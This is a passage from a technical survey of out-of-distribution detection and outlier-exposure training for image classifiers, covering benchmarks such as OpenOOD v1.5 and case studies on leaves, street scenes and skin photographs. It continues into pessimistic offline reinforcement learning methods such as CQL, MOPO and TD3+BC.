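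DUL also barely changed the average error across the 15 corruptions on CIFAR-10, which was 23.71%, compared with 23.64% for the original network. But all these results come from Zhang and colleagues, who tuned the methods differently. They used the standard weights for the older penalties but chose DUL's weights separately for different datasets. On CIFAR-10, they also trained DUL with a learning rate 20 times lower than the one for the older penalties. A lower weight or learning rate might have reduced the older penalties' damage too, as the sweep suggests, so another group needs to test DUL's advantage with every method tuned equally.

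A program that reads only DUL's class probabilities gets no warning about an outlier, because DUL is meant to leave them unchanged. DUL also makes aleatoric uncertainty, the part that represents ambiguity in the image, harder to interpret. It increases another part of the uncertainty while keeping the total fixed, so the aleatoric part must shrink. Zhang and colleagues observed this on photographs of textures, which had not become any less ambiguous.

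### Better calibration without changing the answers

Outliers can also help after training, when a developer adjusts the network's confidence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. The dataset shifts were mostly natural, such as a different mammography scanner, a different staining method for tissue slides or wildlife cameras in new places.

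The simplest method they tested was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, tuned on a validation set. They added photographs of textures to this set, about one for every ten validation examples, and labelled them with equal probability for every class. For single networks, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical scans that look nothing like textures. It worked about as well as a more complex method that was designed for shifted data and also uses outliers.

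The textures make the tuned constant larger, which lowers confidence on every input. Suppose a ten-class network is always 90% confident and is right on 90% of familiar photographs but only 80% of shifted ones. Dividing its logits by 1.2 lowers its confidence to 81%, which is close to its accuracy on the shifted photographs but 9 points too low on the familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several tasks. Unrelated outliers often fail when used in training. Unrelated textures may have been good enough here because adjusting one constant doesn't require the network to learn what outliers look like.

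These findings are compatible with the loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues observed. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest and accuracy is unchanged, whereas training on outliers changes the network's weights and can change its answers.

Calibration can also improve while accuracy falls, so a developer should be careful about using it to measure success. Suppose training on outliers lowers a network's accuracy on shifted photographs from 87% to 73% and its mean confidence from 95% to 75%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 8 points to 2, but the network makes about twice as many errors.

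Roschewitz and colleagues also found that, without any adjustment after training, networks trained with both label smoothing and an entropy penalty on the labelled examples were usually the best calibrated under shift, and their accuracy was similar to that of other networks. For ensembles, however, they found that adding textures to the validation set often made calibration worse. It worked better to tune each member's temperature on familiar data alone and then average the predictions.

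### A tuning procedure

1. **Measure the ordinary network first.** Record its accuracy, calibration and FPR95, using both the maximum softmax probability and energy as scores. If energy alone detects outliers well enough, no penalty is needed.
2. **Prepare three validation sets.** These are familiar examples, altered familiar examples with their correct labels, and outliers from a source not used in training. Keep some kinds of alteration and another source of outliers for the final test.
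3. **Clean the training outliers.** Remove known classes, and give the outliers and the labelled images the same resolution and compression.
4. **Set a limit on lost accuracy.** Choose it before seeing any results, and apply it separately to each important kind of alteration, because an average can hide a failure like the one on glass blur.
5. **Try small weights first.** Fine-tune the same starting network with λ at 0.0001 or lower, then raise it tenfold at a time. Repeat each setting several times, since results on altered photographs vary between runs.
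6. **Choose the lowest FPR95 within the limit.** In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, a limit of one extra point of error on noisy photographs selects the energy loss with λ = 0.001. A limit of five points selects the uniform target with λ = 0.0005.
7. **If no weight qualifies, protect the classifier's answers.** Add a term that preserves its class probabilities to the energy loss, or train a separate detector and leave the classifier's weights unchanged.
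8. **Tune the temperature last.** For a single network that will face shifted inputs, include some outliers in the validation set and check how much calibration on familiar inputs suffers. Then set the detection threshold again, because a new temperature changes the confidence scores and can change their order.

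## Testing whether the training worked

A penalty can work well on the outliers a developer used to tune it and still fail on the inputs the system later receives. The final test therefore needs outliers and altered photographs that the developer didn't use in training or tuning. The rules below largely follow *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers 40 detection methods.

1. Split the outliers by class, not by image, into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
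2. Choose the penalty weight, the scoring rule and the final network using only the validation outliers.
3. Report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.
4. Include altered images of familiar classes, and count them as familiar.
5. Report accuracy on both the ordinary and the altered images.
6. Train from several random seeds and report the spread.
7. Run the same test on a network trained without the penalty, using both the maximum softmax probability and newer scores.

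### What each rule prevents

If the training and test outliers both include bottles, a network can pass the test by recognising bottles, so its score doesn't show how it treats anything new. In the first release of the benchmark *OpenOOD*, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers. This overlap should have favoured methods that train on outliers, yet the first release still concluded that extra outlier data seemed unnecessary or needed more study.

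For the new version, the developers built TIN-597, a set of training outliers that Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used. They started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, which supplies some of the test outliers, and removed 203 that were related to classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. No outlier class now appears in both training and testing, but TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both still come from ImageNet, and their images look alike.

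Test outliers can also be too easy to detect. Some older test sets contain shrunken photographs with obvious resizing artefacts, so a detector can flag them without responding to the objects they show. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves these sets out.

One of the benchmark's experiments shows why choosing a scoring rule requires validation outliers. The developers took a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of faces and tested it on images of textures and scenes. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was 58.4% on textures and 39.7% on scenes. With energy, it was 45.3% and 63.7%. They count this as a success because at least one score beat chance on each set. But the other score did worse than chance each time, so a developer would have to know which kind of outlier to expect in order to pick the right one.

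Tests should report accuracy as well as detection, because a method can improve detection by making the classifier less accurate, or make both worse. UDG, which sorts a mixed pool of unlabelled images into familiar and unfamiliar ones during training, was 68.1% accurate on ImageNet-200, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary network. Its near-OOD AUROC was also nine points lower. Most of the other training methods lost less than one point of accuracy.

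Repeated runs matter most for unstable methods. OpenGAN, which trains a generator to imitate a classifier's features, had an average far-OOD AUROC of 54.6% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs. A single run could have made it look much better or worse than its average. The first release of the benchmark reported only one run per method.

### Outlier exposure on the benchmark

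The table compares outlier exposure with ordinary training. Results are averages over three runs. For outlier exposure, the CIFAR networks used outliers from TIN-597, and the ImageNet-200 networks used the other 800 ImageNet classes. "Best other score" means the highest AUROC any scoring rule reached when applied to the ordinary network after training.

| Known classes | Training and score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
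|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, maximum softmax | 88.03% ± 0.25 | 90.73% ± 0.43 | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.82% ± 0.21 | 96.00% ± 0.13 | 94.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, best other score | 90.64% | 93.48% | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, maximum softmax | 80.27% ± 0.11 | 77.76% ± 0.44 | 77.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 88.30% ± 0.10 | 81.41% ± 1.49 | 76.84% |
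| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, best other score | 81.05% | 82.92% | 77.25% |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary, maximum softmax | 83.34% ± 0.06 | 90.13% ± 0.09 | 86.37% |
| ImageNet-200 | Outlier exposure | 84.84% ± 0.16 | 89.02% ± 0.18 | 85.82% |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary, best other score | 83.69% | 93.90% | 86.37% |

Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD result on all three tasks, but on ImageNet-200 it beat the ordinary network by only 1.5 points. Its far-OOD result there was 1.1 points worse than the ordinary network's, a difference several times larger than the spread between runs. Averaging the near and far results would have hidden this drop, since the average is 86.9% for outlier exposure and 86.7% for the ordinary network.

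*OpenOOD v1.5* also concludes that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones, as Tiny ImageNet resembles TIN-597.

The "best other score" rows overstate how well any single scoring rule performs, because a different rule did best in each of the six cases. ASH, which removes most of the activity in a late layer before computing the score, did best on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, it reached only 78.5%, 12 points below the maximum softmax probability. A developer who picked a rule using validation outliers would probably get worse results than these rows suggest. Even so, trying several rules requires no training, so a penalty should have to beat the rule that does best in validation.

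Some methods that train without outliers also did well. LogitNorm reached a far-OOD AUROC of 96.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly above outlier exposure, although Peng and colleagues found that LogitNorm gave no gain on other test sets. More elaborate ways of using outliers did worse than the original outlier exposure loss. MCD, which trains several output layers to disagree on outliers, had a near-OOD AUROC of 77.1% on CIFAR-100, below the ordinary network.

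The labels "near" and "far" also mean different things on different tasks. The developers sorted the test sets for CIFAR by content. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, and they found it hard to say which outliers were close, so they sorted its test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder on ImageNet by definition.

### All 1,000 ImageNet classes

The benchmark includes no outlier-trained method for the full ImageNet-1K task. Its developers say that suitable training images that don't overlap with the test outliers are hard to find, and that no such method had been shown to work at that scale. One of the near-OOD test sets alone covers 980 categories from the larger version of ImageNet, which is the obvious source of training outliers.

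In 2024, Wang, Vaze and Han tried outlier exposure on all 1,000 classes, using two outlier sets. The more helpful set raised the AUROC by at most about two points.

Scoring rules and data augmentation gave larger gains in *OpenOOD v1.5*. An ordinary ImageNet-1K network scored with the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD data and 85.2% on far-OOD data. Scoring it with ASH raised these to 78.2% and 95.7%. Adding AugMix, which trains the network on blends of each image with altered copies of itself, raised the ASH results to 82.2% and 96.1%, and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. *OpenOOD v1.5* suggests that more varied training images make a network rely less on incidental patterns that outliers may share.

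Later results have not shown a clear advantage for training with outliers on larger tasks. On ImageNet-200, Wan and colleagues' softened labels still did worse on far-OOD inputs than training without outliers, and Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD, which needs no collected outliers, is competitive with outlier exposure.

### Counting altered photographs as familiar

A detector that passes the standard test may be reacting to anything unusual about an image, including blur. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore adds a second test, *full-spectrum detection*, in which images of known classes count as familiar even if they differ from the training images. These include images with noise, blur or other corruptions, drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, and a new collection of ordinary photographs.

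On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points when about 50,000 altered images were added to the 45,000 ordinary photographs of familiar objects. With the maximum softmax probability, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The overall AUROC is the average for the two groups, weighted by size, so the AUROC for the altered images alone must be about 47%. This means the network tends to be slightly more confident about an unknown object in a normal photograph than about a known object in an altered one.

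MOS dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It assigns an image to a broad group of classes, then to a class within that group. The best result was 69.7%, from AugMix combined with SHE, which scores an image by comparing its features with a stored template for each class.

The developers give two arguments against flagging altered images. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and a system that discards every flagged answer wastes any ability the classifier has to handle blur. But this classifier's accuracy was only 54.4% over all the familiar images, which works out at about 35% on the altered ones. A detector that accepted every altered image would let through roughly two wrong labels for every right one, and the full-spectrum test would score all of those acceptances as correct.

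The paper reports full-spectrum results only for ImageNet-1K, so none of them are for networks trained on outliers. Developers who use outlier exposure have particular reason to run the test themselves, because this training can sharply reduce accuracy on altered photographs.

### Testing whether low confidence predicts errors

*Failure detection*, which Jaeger and colleagues argued for in 2022, tests whether the model is less confident in its errors than in its correct answers, whatever caused the errors. A mislabelled blurred dog and a house number labelled "truck" both count as errors, while a blurred dog that the model labels correctly should get higher confidence.

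Suppose a classifier receives eight photographs of known classes and two outliers. It labels five of the eight correctly and can only get the outliers wrong. The table ranks all ten inputs by the classifier's confidence, from highest to lowest, under two scoring rules, A and B.

| Rank | Rule A | Errors so far, A | Rule B | Errors so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | wrong | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0 | right | 1 |
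| 3 | right | 0 | right | 1 |
| 4 | right | 0 | wrong | 2 |
| 5 | outlier | 1 | right | 2 |
| 6 | right | 1 | right | 2 |
| 7 | wrong | 2 | wrong | 3 |
| 8 | wrong | 3 | right | 3 |
| 9 | outlier | 4 | outlier | 4 |
| 10 | wrong | 5 | outlier | 5 |

B detects outliers perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, while A reaches 69%. But if the system answers its four most confident inputs and passes the rest to a person, it makes no errors with A and two with B. If it answers its six most confident inputs, it makes one error with A and two with B.

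A *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate against the share of inputs answered. "Coverage" here means that share, not the part of the input space with enough training data. The area under the curve summarises it, and a smaller area is better. In this example, the average error rate over the ten possible cut-offs is 20% for A and 48% for B.

The curve depends on both accuracy and ranking, so it is useful for judging a penalty that changes both. Suppose a penalty raises a network's errors from 13 to 27 in every 100 inputs but gives all the errors lower confidence than the correct answers, while the original network's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct. If people check the 10 least confident answers, the penalised network gets 17 of the remaining 90 wrong, or 19%, and the original gets about 13% wrong. If they check 20, the penalised network gets 7 of the remaining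 80 wrong, or 9%, and the original still gets about 13% wrong, so which network is better depends on how many answers people can check.

Malinin, Band and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *Shifts*, a 2021 collection of datasets that includes records from a commercial weather service. They trained ensembles of ten decision-tree models to predict the type of precipitation in tropical, dry and mild climates. They then tested the ensembles on other records from the same months and climates, and on later records from snowy and polar climates. Accuracy was 68.2% on the familiar climates and 46.7% on the new ones.

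The table gives three scores on the combined test data. The error-prediction score is the area under a curve like the one above, but with F1 plotted for each share of inputs answered. F1 rewards accepting good predictions and rejecting bad ones. A higher error-prediction score is better.

| Score | AUROC for spotting new climates | Error-prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 66.2% | 58.2% |
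| Entropy | 66.8% | 57.9% |
| Mutual information | 83.4% | 57.0% |

Mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, was 17 points better than confidence at recognising the new climates and slightly worse at predicting errors. Temperature forecasts showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that some weather is hard to predict even in a familiar climate. The ensemble members then make similar low-confidence predictions, so mutual information is low even though many of the predictions are wrong.

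These models were trained without a penalty on extrapolation, so the experiment compares scores, not training methods. But it shows that the method with the best AUROC on outliers can be the wrong choice for a system that needs to catch errors. Malinin and colleagues also point out that a model can be accurate on some shifted inputs and poor on rare familiar ones, so knowing whether an input is familiar or shifted isn't enough to tell whether the model's answer is right.

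A developer can run failure detection on a mixture of ordinary images, altered images and outliers. The proportions should match what the system will receive, because they affect the result. In the example above, B would lose its only advantage if there were no outliers.

### Diseased apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested several of the training methods on a classifier that labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases, using a dataset of 15,675 photographs. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the five classes, and the other columns give AUROC.

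| Training | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Five separate yes/no outputs | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy loss | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra "other" class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Both penalties helped a great deal and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. The extra class did better than either, but Shah recommends the energy loss and treats the extra class as an upper limit because it requires known, labelled outliers. Outlier exposure and the energy loss used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers, so the comparison looks fair, though Shah trained the extra-class network from its ImageNet starting weights and fine-tuned the other two from the finished leaf classifier.

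The near-perfect scores may be due more to an easy test than to the method. A person can easily tell cars, textures and flowers from apple leaves. A harder and more useful test would use apple leaves with a disease missing from training. The original dataset has rarer classes that could have been used for this, but Shah left them out.

Two other methods achieved part of the gain without outliers. Replacing the softmax with five separate yes/no outputs, so that the classes no longer compete for probability, raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%. Measuring the distance from a flower's features to those of the five nearest training leaves gave 81% with the ordinary network, almost as good as outlier exposure. Without these two comparisons, the doubling of the AUROC would seem to be due entirely to outlier exposure.

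The results also call for caution because Shah reports the best configuration found for each method and no repeated runs. The paper gives two different figures for the ordinary network on flowers, 41.5% in the main results and 58% in a later analysis. They add up to about 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the score.

Shah's account of failed training runs is useful to anyone with a small dataset. Training with outlier exposure from scratch didn't converge reliably on about 10,000 images, and a high λ with a high learning rate made the network give every class nearly equal probability on images of real leaves. WOODS was the hardest to train. In early runs, the weight on its false-alarm limit grew out of control and validation accuracy fell by 20%, until Shah capped the weight and loosened the limit.

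### Unexpected objects on the road

A car's object detector draws boxes around the things it recognises. It is trained to treat everything unlabelled as background, so it may draw no box around a sofa on the road. A penalty on confidence can't fix this, because there is no prediction whose confidence it could lower.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained an object detector with an added class for unknown objects. They used an image generator to paint about 90 kinds of unusual object, such as penguins, into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a labelled object. They then used a second detector to check what had been painted and where, because the generator sometimes replaced a car with another car instead of the requested object, which would have taught the first detector that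 cars are unknown objects. They found 1,307 such cars and restored the originals.

The table shows how many real unknown objects each detector found in three public test sets, and how many false alarms it raised. For the detector trained only on known classes, any box around an unknown object counts as finding it.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Known classes only: found / false alarms | VOS: found / false alarms | Painted outliers: found / false alarms |
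|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

VOS creates its outliers from the features of boxes the detector has already drawn, so it doesn't teach the detector to draw new ones. Painted outliers do teach this, and a detector trained with them found 85% of the objects on RoadObstacle. But half of its alarms on RoadObstacle were false, and on LostAndFound it raised two false alarms for every object it found. A car that braked for every false alarm would be unusable, so the system would need further checks before acting.

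Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much it helped that 20 of the painted kinds of object occur in the test sets. Removing these 20 kinds from training lowered one detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 100 that combines objects found with false alarms) by at most 1.5 points. Removing 20 other kinds lowered it by up to 0.5 points. With another detector, the largest losses from the same two removals were 3.6 and 4.1 points. Most of the loss seems to come from having less variety, so the detector wasn't just recognising objects it had seen in training. Other researchers could easily repeat this check.

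Average precision on the known classes fell from 40.8 to 38.8. Cars lost 1.2 points, but bicycles lost 3.5 and trailers 3.2, because these two classes were rare and the painting had replaced some of their examples. As with λ for image classifiers, a small amount of outlier training gave most of the gain. With a quarter of the painted outliers, average precision on RoadObstacle was 46.4, compared with 48.7 with all of them and 12.0 with none, and the known classes lost only 0.4 points.

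### Ink on skin photographs

Anthony and colleagues found that detectors did better on marks on medical images when the marks looked more like the familiar objects, the opposite of what one might expect. They compared red and black ink on photographs of skin lesions, but differences in the ink's position or thickness could have explained the result. They therefore digitally recoloured the colour charts that appear in some photographs and left everything else unchanged. Most methods still detected lesion-coloured charts better than black ones.

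In a second experiment, the researchers changed the familiar object instead. They trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart is bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was on average 6.3 points lower for dark squares than for bright ones. The researchers then darkened the heart in every image and trained new classifiers. This time the AUROC was 4.3 points lower for bright squares than for dark ones. The detector therefore seems to do better on some squares because they resemble the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis.

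Their explanation is that familiar images already vary a lot along the directions in feature space that respond to colour. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to variation along those directions, so a large change in colour adds little to an image's score. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap for several methods. Training with random colour changes gave mixed results, and strong changes lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

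The effect appeared across most of the 40 methods tested, each with 25 random seeds. On the skin photographs, scores based on internal features lost an average of 7.1 AUROC points for dissimilar colours, while scores based on confidence lost 1.5. Five of the 40 methods change how the classifier trains, including outlier exposure and a reject class, both with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. These five lost 6.5 points on average, with large differences between them. On green, purple and black ink, none of the five reached an AUROC of 70%, while the best score applied after ordinary training reached 75%. Photographs of cars and birds are probably poor training outliers for detecting ink on skin, so this result is weak evidence of what well-chosen outliers could do.

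Missing these marks matters because the classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink. Pooling the test results for all ink colours would hide the weakness. Developers should report results for each kind of artefact, including those that look nothing like the object of interest.

### Missing evidence from systems in use

The leaf, street and skin studies all used stored images, and none followed a system in use. The weather records come from a working service, but Malinin and colleagues also tested their models on past data. None of these tests shows how often unfamiliar inputs arrive or how people respond to the alarms.

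A detector's usefulness can depend heavily on how common outliers are. Suppose an orchard app receives 100,000 photographs, of which 100 show flowers instead of apple leaves. Shah's network with the energy loss wrongly accepts 21% of flowers when the threshold is set to accept 95% of leaves. It would flag 79 flowers and 4,995 leaves, so fewer than 2% of the flagged photographs would be flowers. If half the photographs showed flowers, that share would be 94%, although the AUROC would be the same.

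A field study would have to check a random sample of the accepted inputs as well as the flagged ones, to find outliers that the detector missed. It would also need a comparison group that used the same classifier trained without the penalty. In each group, the study should count the wrong decisions people made, because a reviewer who has seen fifty false alarms in a row may approve the next flagged input without looking.

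## Pessimistic training for agents that learn from fixed data

Pessimistic training lowers an agent's estimated value of actions that the data barely cover, whereas the penalty for a classifier lowers its confidence in a label. A classifier that is unsure about a photograph can pass it to a person, but an agent that sets a patient's drug dose at every visit has to choose some dose each time, so a warning alone isn't enough to tell it which dose to choose.

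### Learning from a log

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent observes a *state*, such as a patient's test results, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and training searches for a policy with a high total reward. The agent usually learns by trial and error. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that early mistakes can have serious consequences when the agent deals with patients or customers, and that accurate simulators of people are hard to build.

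*Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic difficulties: the log covers only some states and actions, and the policy to be learned differs from the one that produced the log.

Many methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Each step into the future reduces a reward's weight by a factor $\gamma$, such as 0.99. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

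$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the log, but the maximum runs over all actions, including those that nobody tried in $s'$.

Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 5, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2, as often too low as too high. The highest of the ten estimates is then 8.1 on average. This excess of 3.1 enters the target for the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. If the same thing happens at every step, the overestimate grows towards about 305. Actions with little data have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to have the highest estimates. An agent that can experiment would try the overrated action, receive less than it expected and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't do this.

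A common safeguard is to train several Q-functions and use the lowest estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated one-legged robot by comparing the learned policy's predicted value with its actual return. On one dataset, the prediction was too high by 26 trillion with two Q-functions and by 885,000 with twenty.

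### Choosing by the lower bound

The simplest case has one decision and two options, with rewards between 0 and 1. Option A averaged 0.6 over 1,000 trials, and option B averaged 0.8 over 4. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average of $n$ independent trials lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table uses $\delta = 0.05$.

| Option | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
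|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| B | 4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A pessimistic agent compares the lower bounds and chooses A. B would need 32 trials averaging 0.8 before its lower bound passed A's. An agent that could experiment would have good reason to try B, because B's upper bound is higher and a few more trials would show whether the 0.8 was luck.

B may still be the better bet. Under a prior equivalent to two trials with an average of 0.5, the estimate is 0.70 for B and still 0.60 for A, so an agent maximising expected reward under this prior would choose B. The lower bound gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior.

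### What the data must cover

This guarantee needs good data on only one option, the best one. Write $L$ for an option's lower bound and $w$ for its margin. If all the margins hold, then

$$\text{mean(chosen)} \ge L(\text{chosen}) \ge L(\text{best}) \ge \text{mean(best)} - 2w(\text{best}).$$

The agent therefore loses at most twice the best option's margin. If A is the best of a hundred options, the loss is at most 0.09, even if nobody has tried the other 99. An agent that chooses the highest average has no such bound, because one badly estimated option can make it choose wrongly.

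Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) extended the argument to sequences of decisions. The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the total uncertainty along the path that the best policy would take. The data need to cover only the states and actions on that path, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. No single recorded run has to contain the whole path, since an agent can join the first half of one run to the second half of another.

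The result assumes that the uncertainty estimates bound the real errors for all states and actions at once, with high probability. Jin and colleagues construct such estimates for problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. If the logged data contain none of the states the best policy visits, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

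### Subtracting an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied the idea to an agent that practises in a learned model of its environment:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the log to predict the next state and reward, each with a standard deviation.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy act in the model for a few steps.
3. Subtract $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each predicted reward, where $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts.
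4. Train the policy on these imagined steps together with some real ones.

In the earlier example of an agent learning from a log, the estimated reward was 6 for a familiar action and 9, give or take 5, for an unfamiliar one. If the familiar action's uncertainty is 0.5 and the agent considers only this reward, it takes the unfamiliar action when $\lambda$ is below 0.67 and the familiar one when $\lambda$ is above 0.67.

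The theory behind the subtraction starts from the difference between the return that the model predicts and the true return. This difference is a sum over steps of how much each error about the next state changes the value of what follows. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, no state is worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ therefore makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true one, provided that $u$ is at least as large as the model's error. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

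$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi\big[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the true return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along the path of policy $\pi$ in the model. This has the same form as the bound for a single decision.

In practice, nobody knows whether $u$ is large enough, because a network can predict a small standard deviation where it has no data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the theory gives a $\lambda$ of 99, but their $u$ has different units from the theoretical $u$, so they tuned $\lambda$ and used values from 0.5 to 5.

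Other methods need no model of the environment and take the minimum over an ensemble of Q-functions. If the ensemble members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the minimum of ten 1.54 and the minimum of a hundred 2.51. The number of networks therefore sets the strength of the penalty, and a strong penalty takes a lot of compute. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the plain minimum often needs a large ensemble to be stable, which may explain why twenty networks were too few in the tests on the one-legged robot. EDAC, from *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), adds a term that makes the networks differ more, and it needs up to 90% fewer of them.

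### Pushing down the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, doesn't estimate uncertainty. Its loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. The right-hand term is ordinary Q-learning on the log. The left-hand term is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that uses the Q-values as logits and the recorded action as the correct label.

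Suppose the recorded action has a value of 6 and an untried one has a value of 9. The softmax gives the recorded action a probability of 4.7%, so the penalty is $3.05\alpha$. Its gradient lowers the untried action's value and raises the recorded action's value, each with strength $0.95\alpha$. The ordinary loss pulls the recorded action's value back to its target, but nothing pulls the untried action's value back up. The gradient weakens as the untried action's value falls relative to the recorded one's, and its strength is only $0.05\alpha$ once the untried action is 3 points below.

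The lower-bound theorem concerns a version that pushes down the actions of the current policy $\pi$. Let $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ be the share of each action in the log. With a separate table entry for every state and action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the log contains action A 90% of the time and B 10%, the new policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%, and $\alpha$ is 1. One update raises the value of A by 0.78 and lowers the value of B by 7. The average value, weighted by how often the new policy takes each action, falls by 5.4. This average can never rise, and it stays the same only if the policy matches the log.

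Kumar and colleagues prove that, if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value in every recorded state, with high probability. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the data grow. The bound applies to the policy's average over its actions, so single actions such as A can still be overrated. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears at least once in each recorded state. It therefore doesn't cover untried actions, which motivate the method but would make the formula divide by zero. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

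In the test on the one-legged robot, CQL's predictions were below the actual return on all three datasets, by 43, 11 and 7. When CQL was changed to push values down without raising those of recorded actions, its predictions were too low by 151, 23 and 157.

### Staying near the recorded actions

Kumar and colleagues also show that this version of CQL is equivalent to maximising the return in a model built from the log, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded policy. TD3+BC, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), imposes such a penalty directly. It takes an existing algorithm, TD3, and adds one term to the training of the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting loss as

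$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2\big],$$

where $a$ is the recorded action. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the value and not the penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ means less caution.

If the recorded steering angle is 0 and the estimated value rises by 2 per degree, the loss is lowest at $\lambda$ degrees. Multiplying all rewards by ten would move the minimum to $10\lambda$ degrees, although the task is the same. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes how TD3+BC prevents this by dividing the estimated values by their average size in each batch.

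The added term treats good and bad recorded actions alike. If half the drivers in a log passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, driving straight into it minimises the squared distance, and only the value estimate can prevent the policy from doing so. Still, TD3+BC matched the best methods of its time with less than half the computation.

### Results on simulated robots

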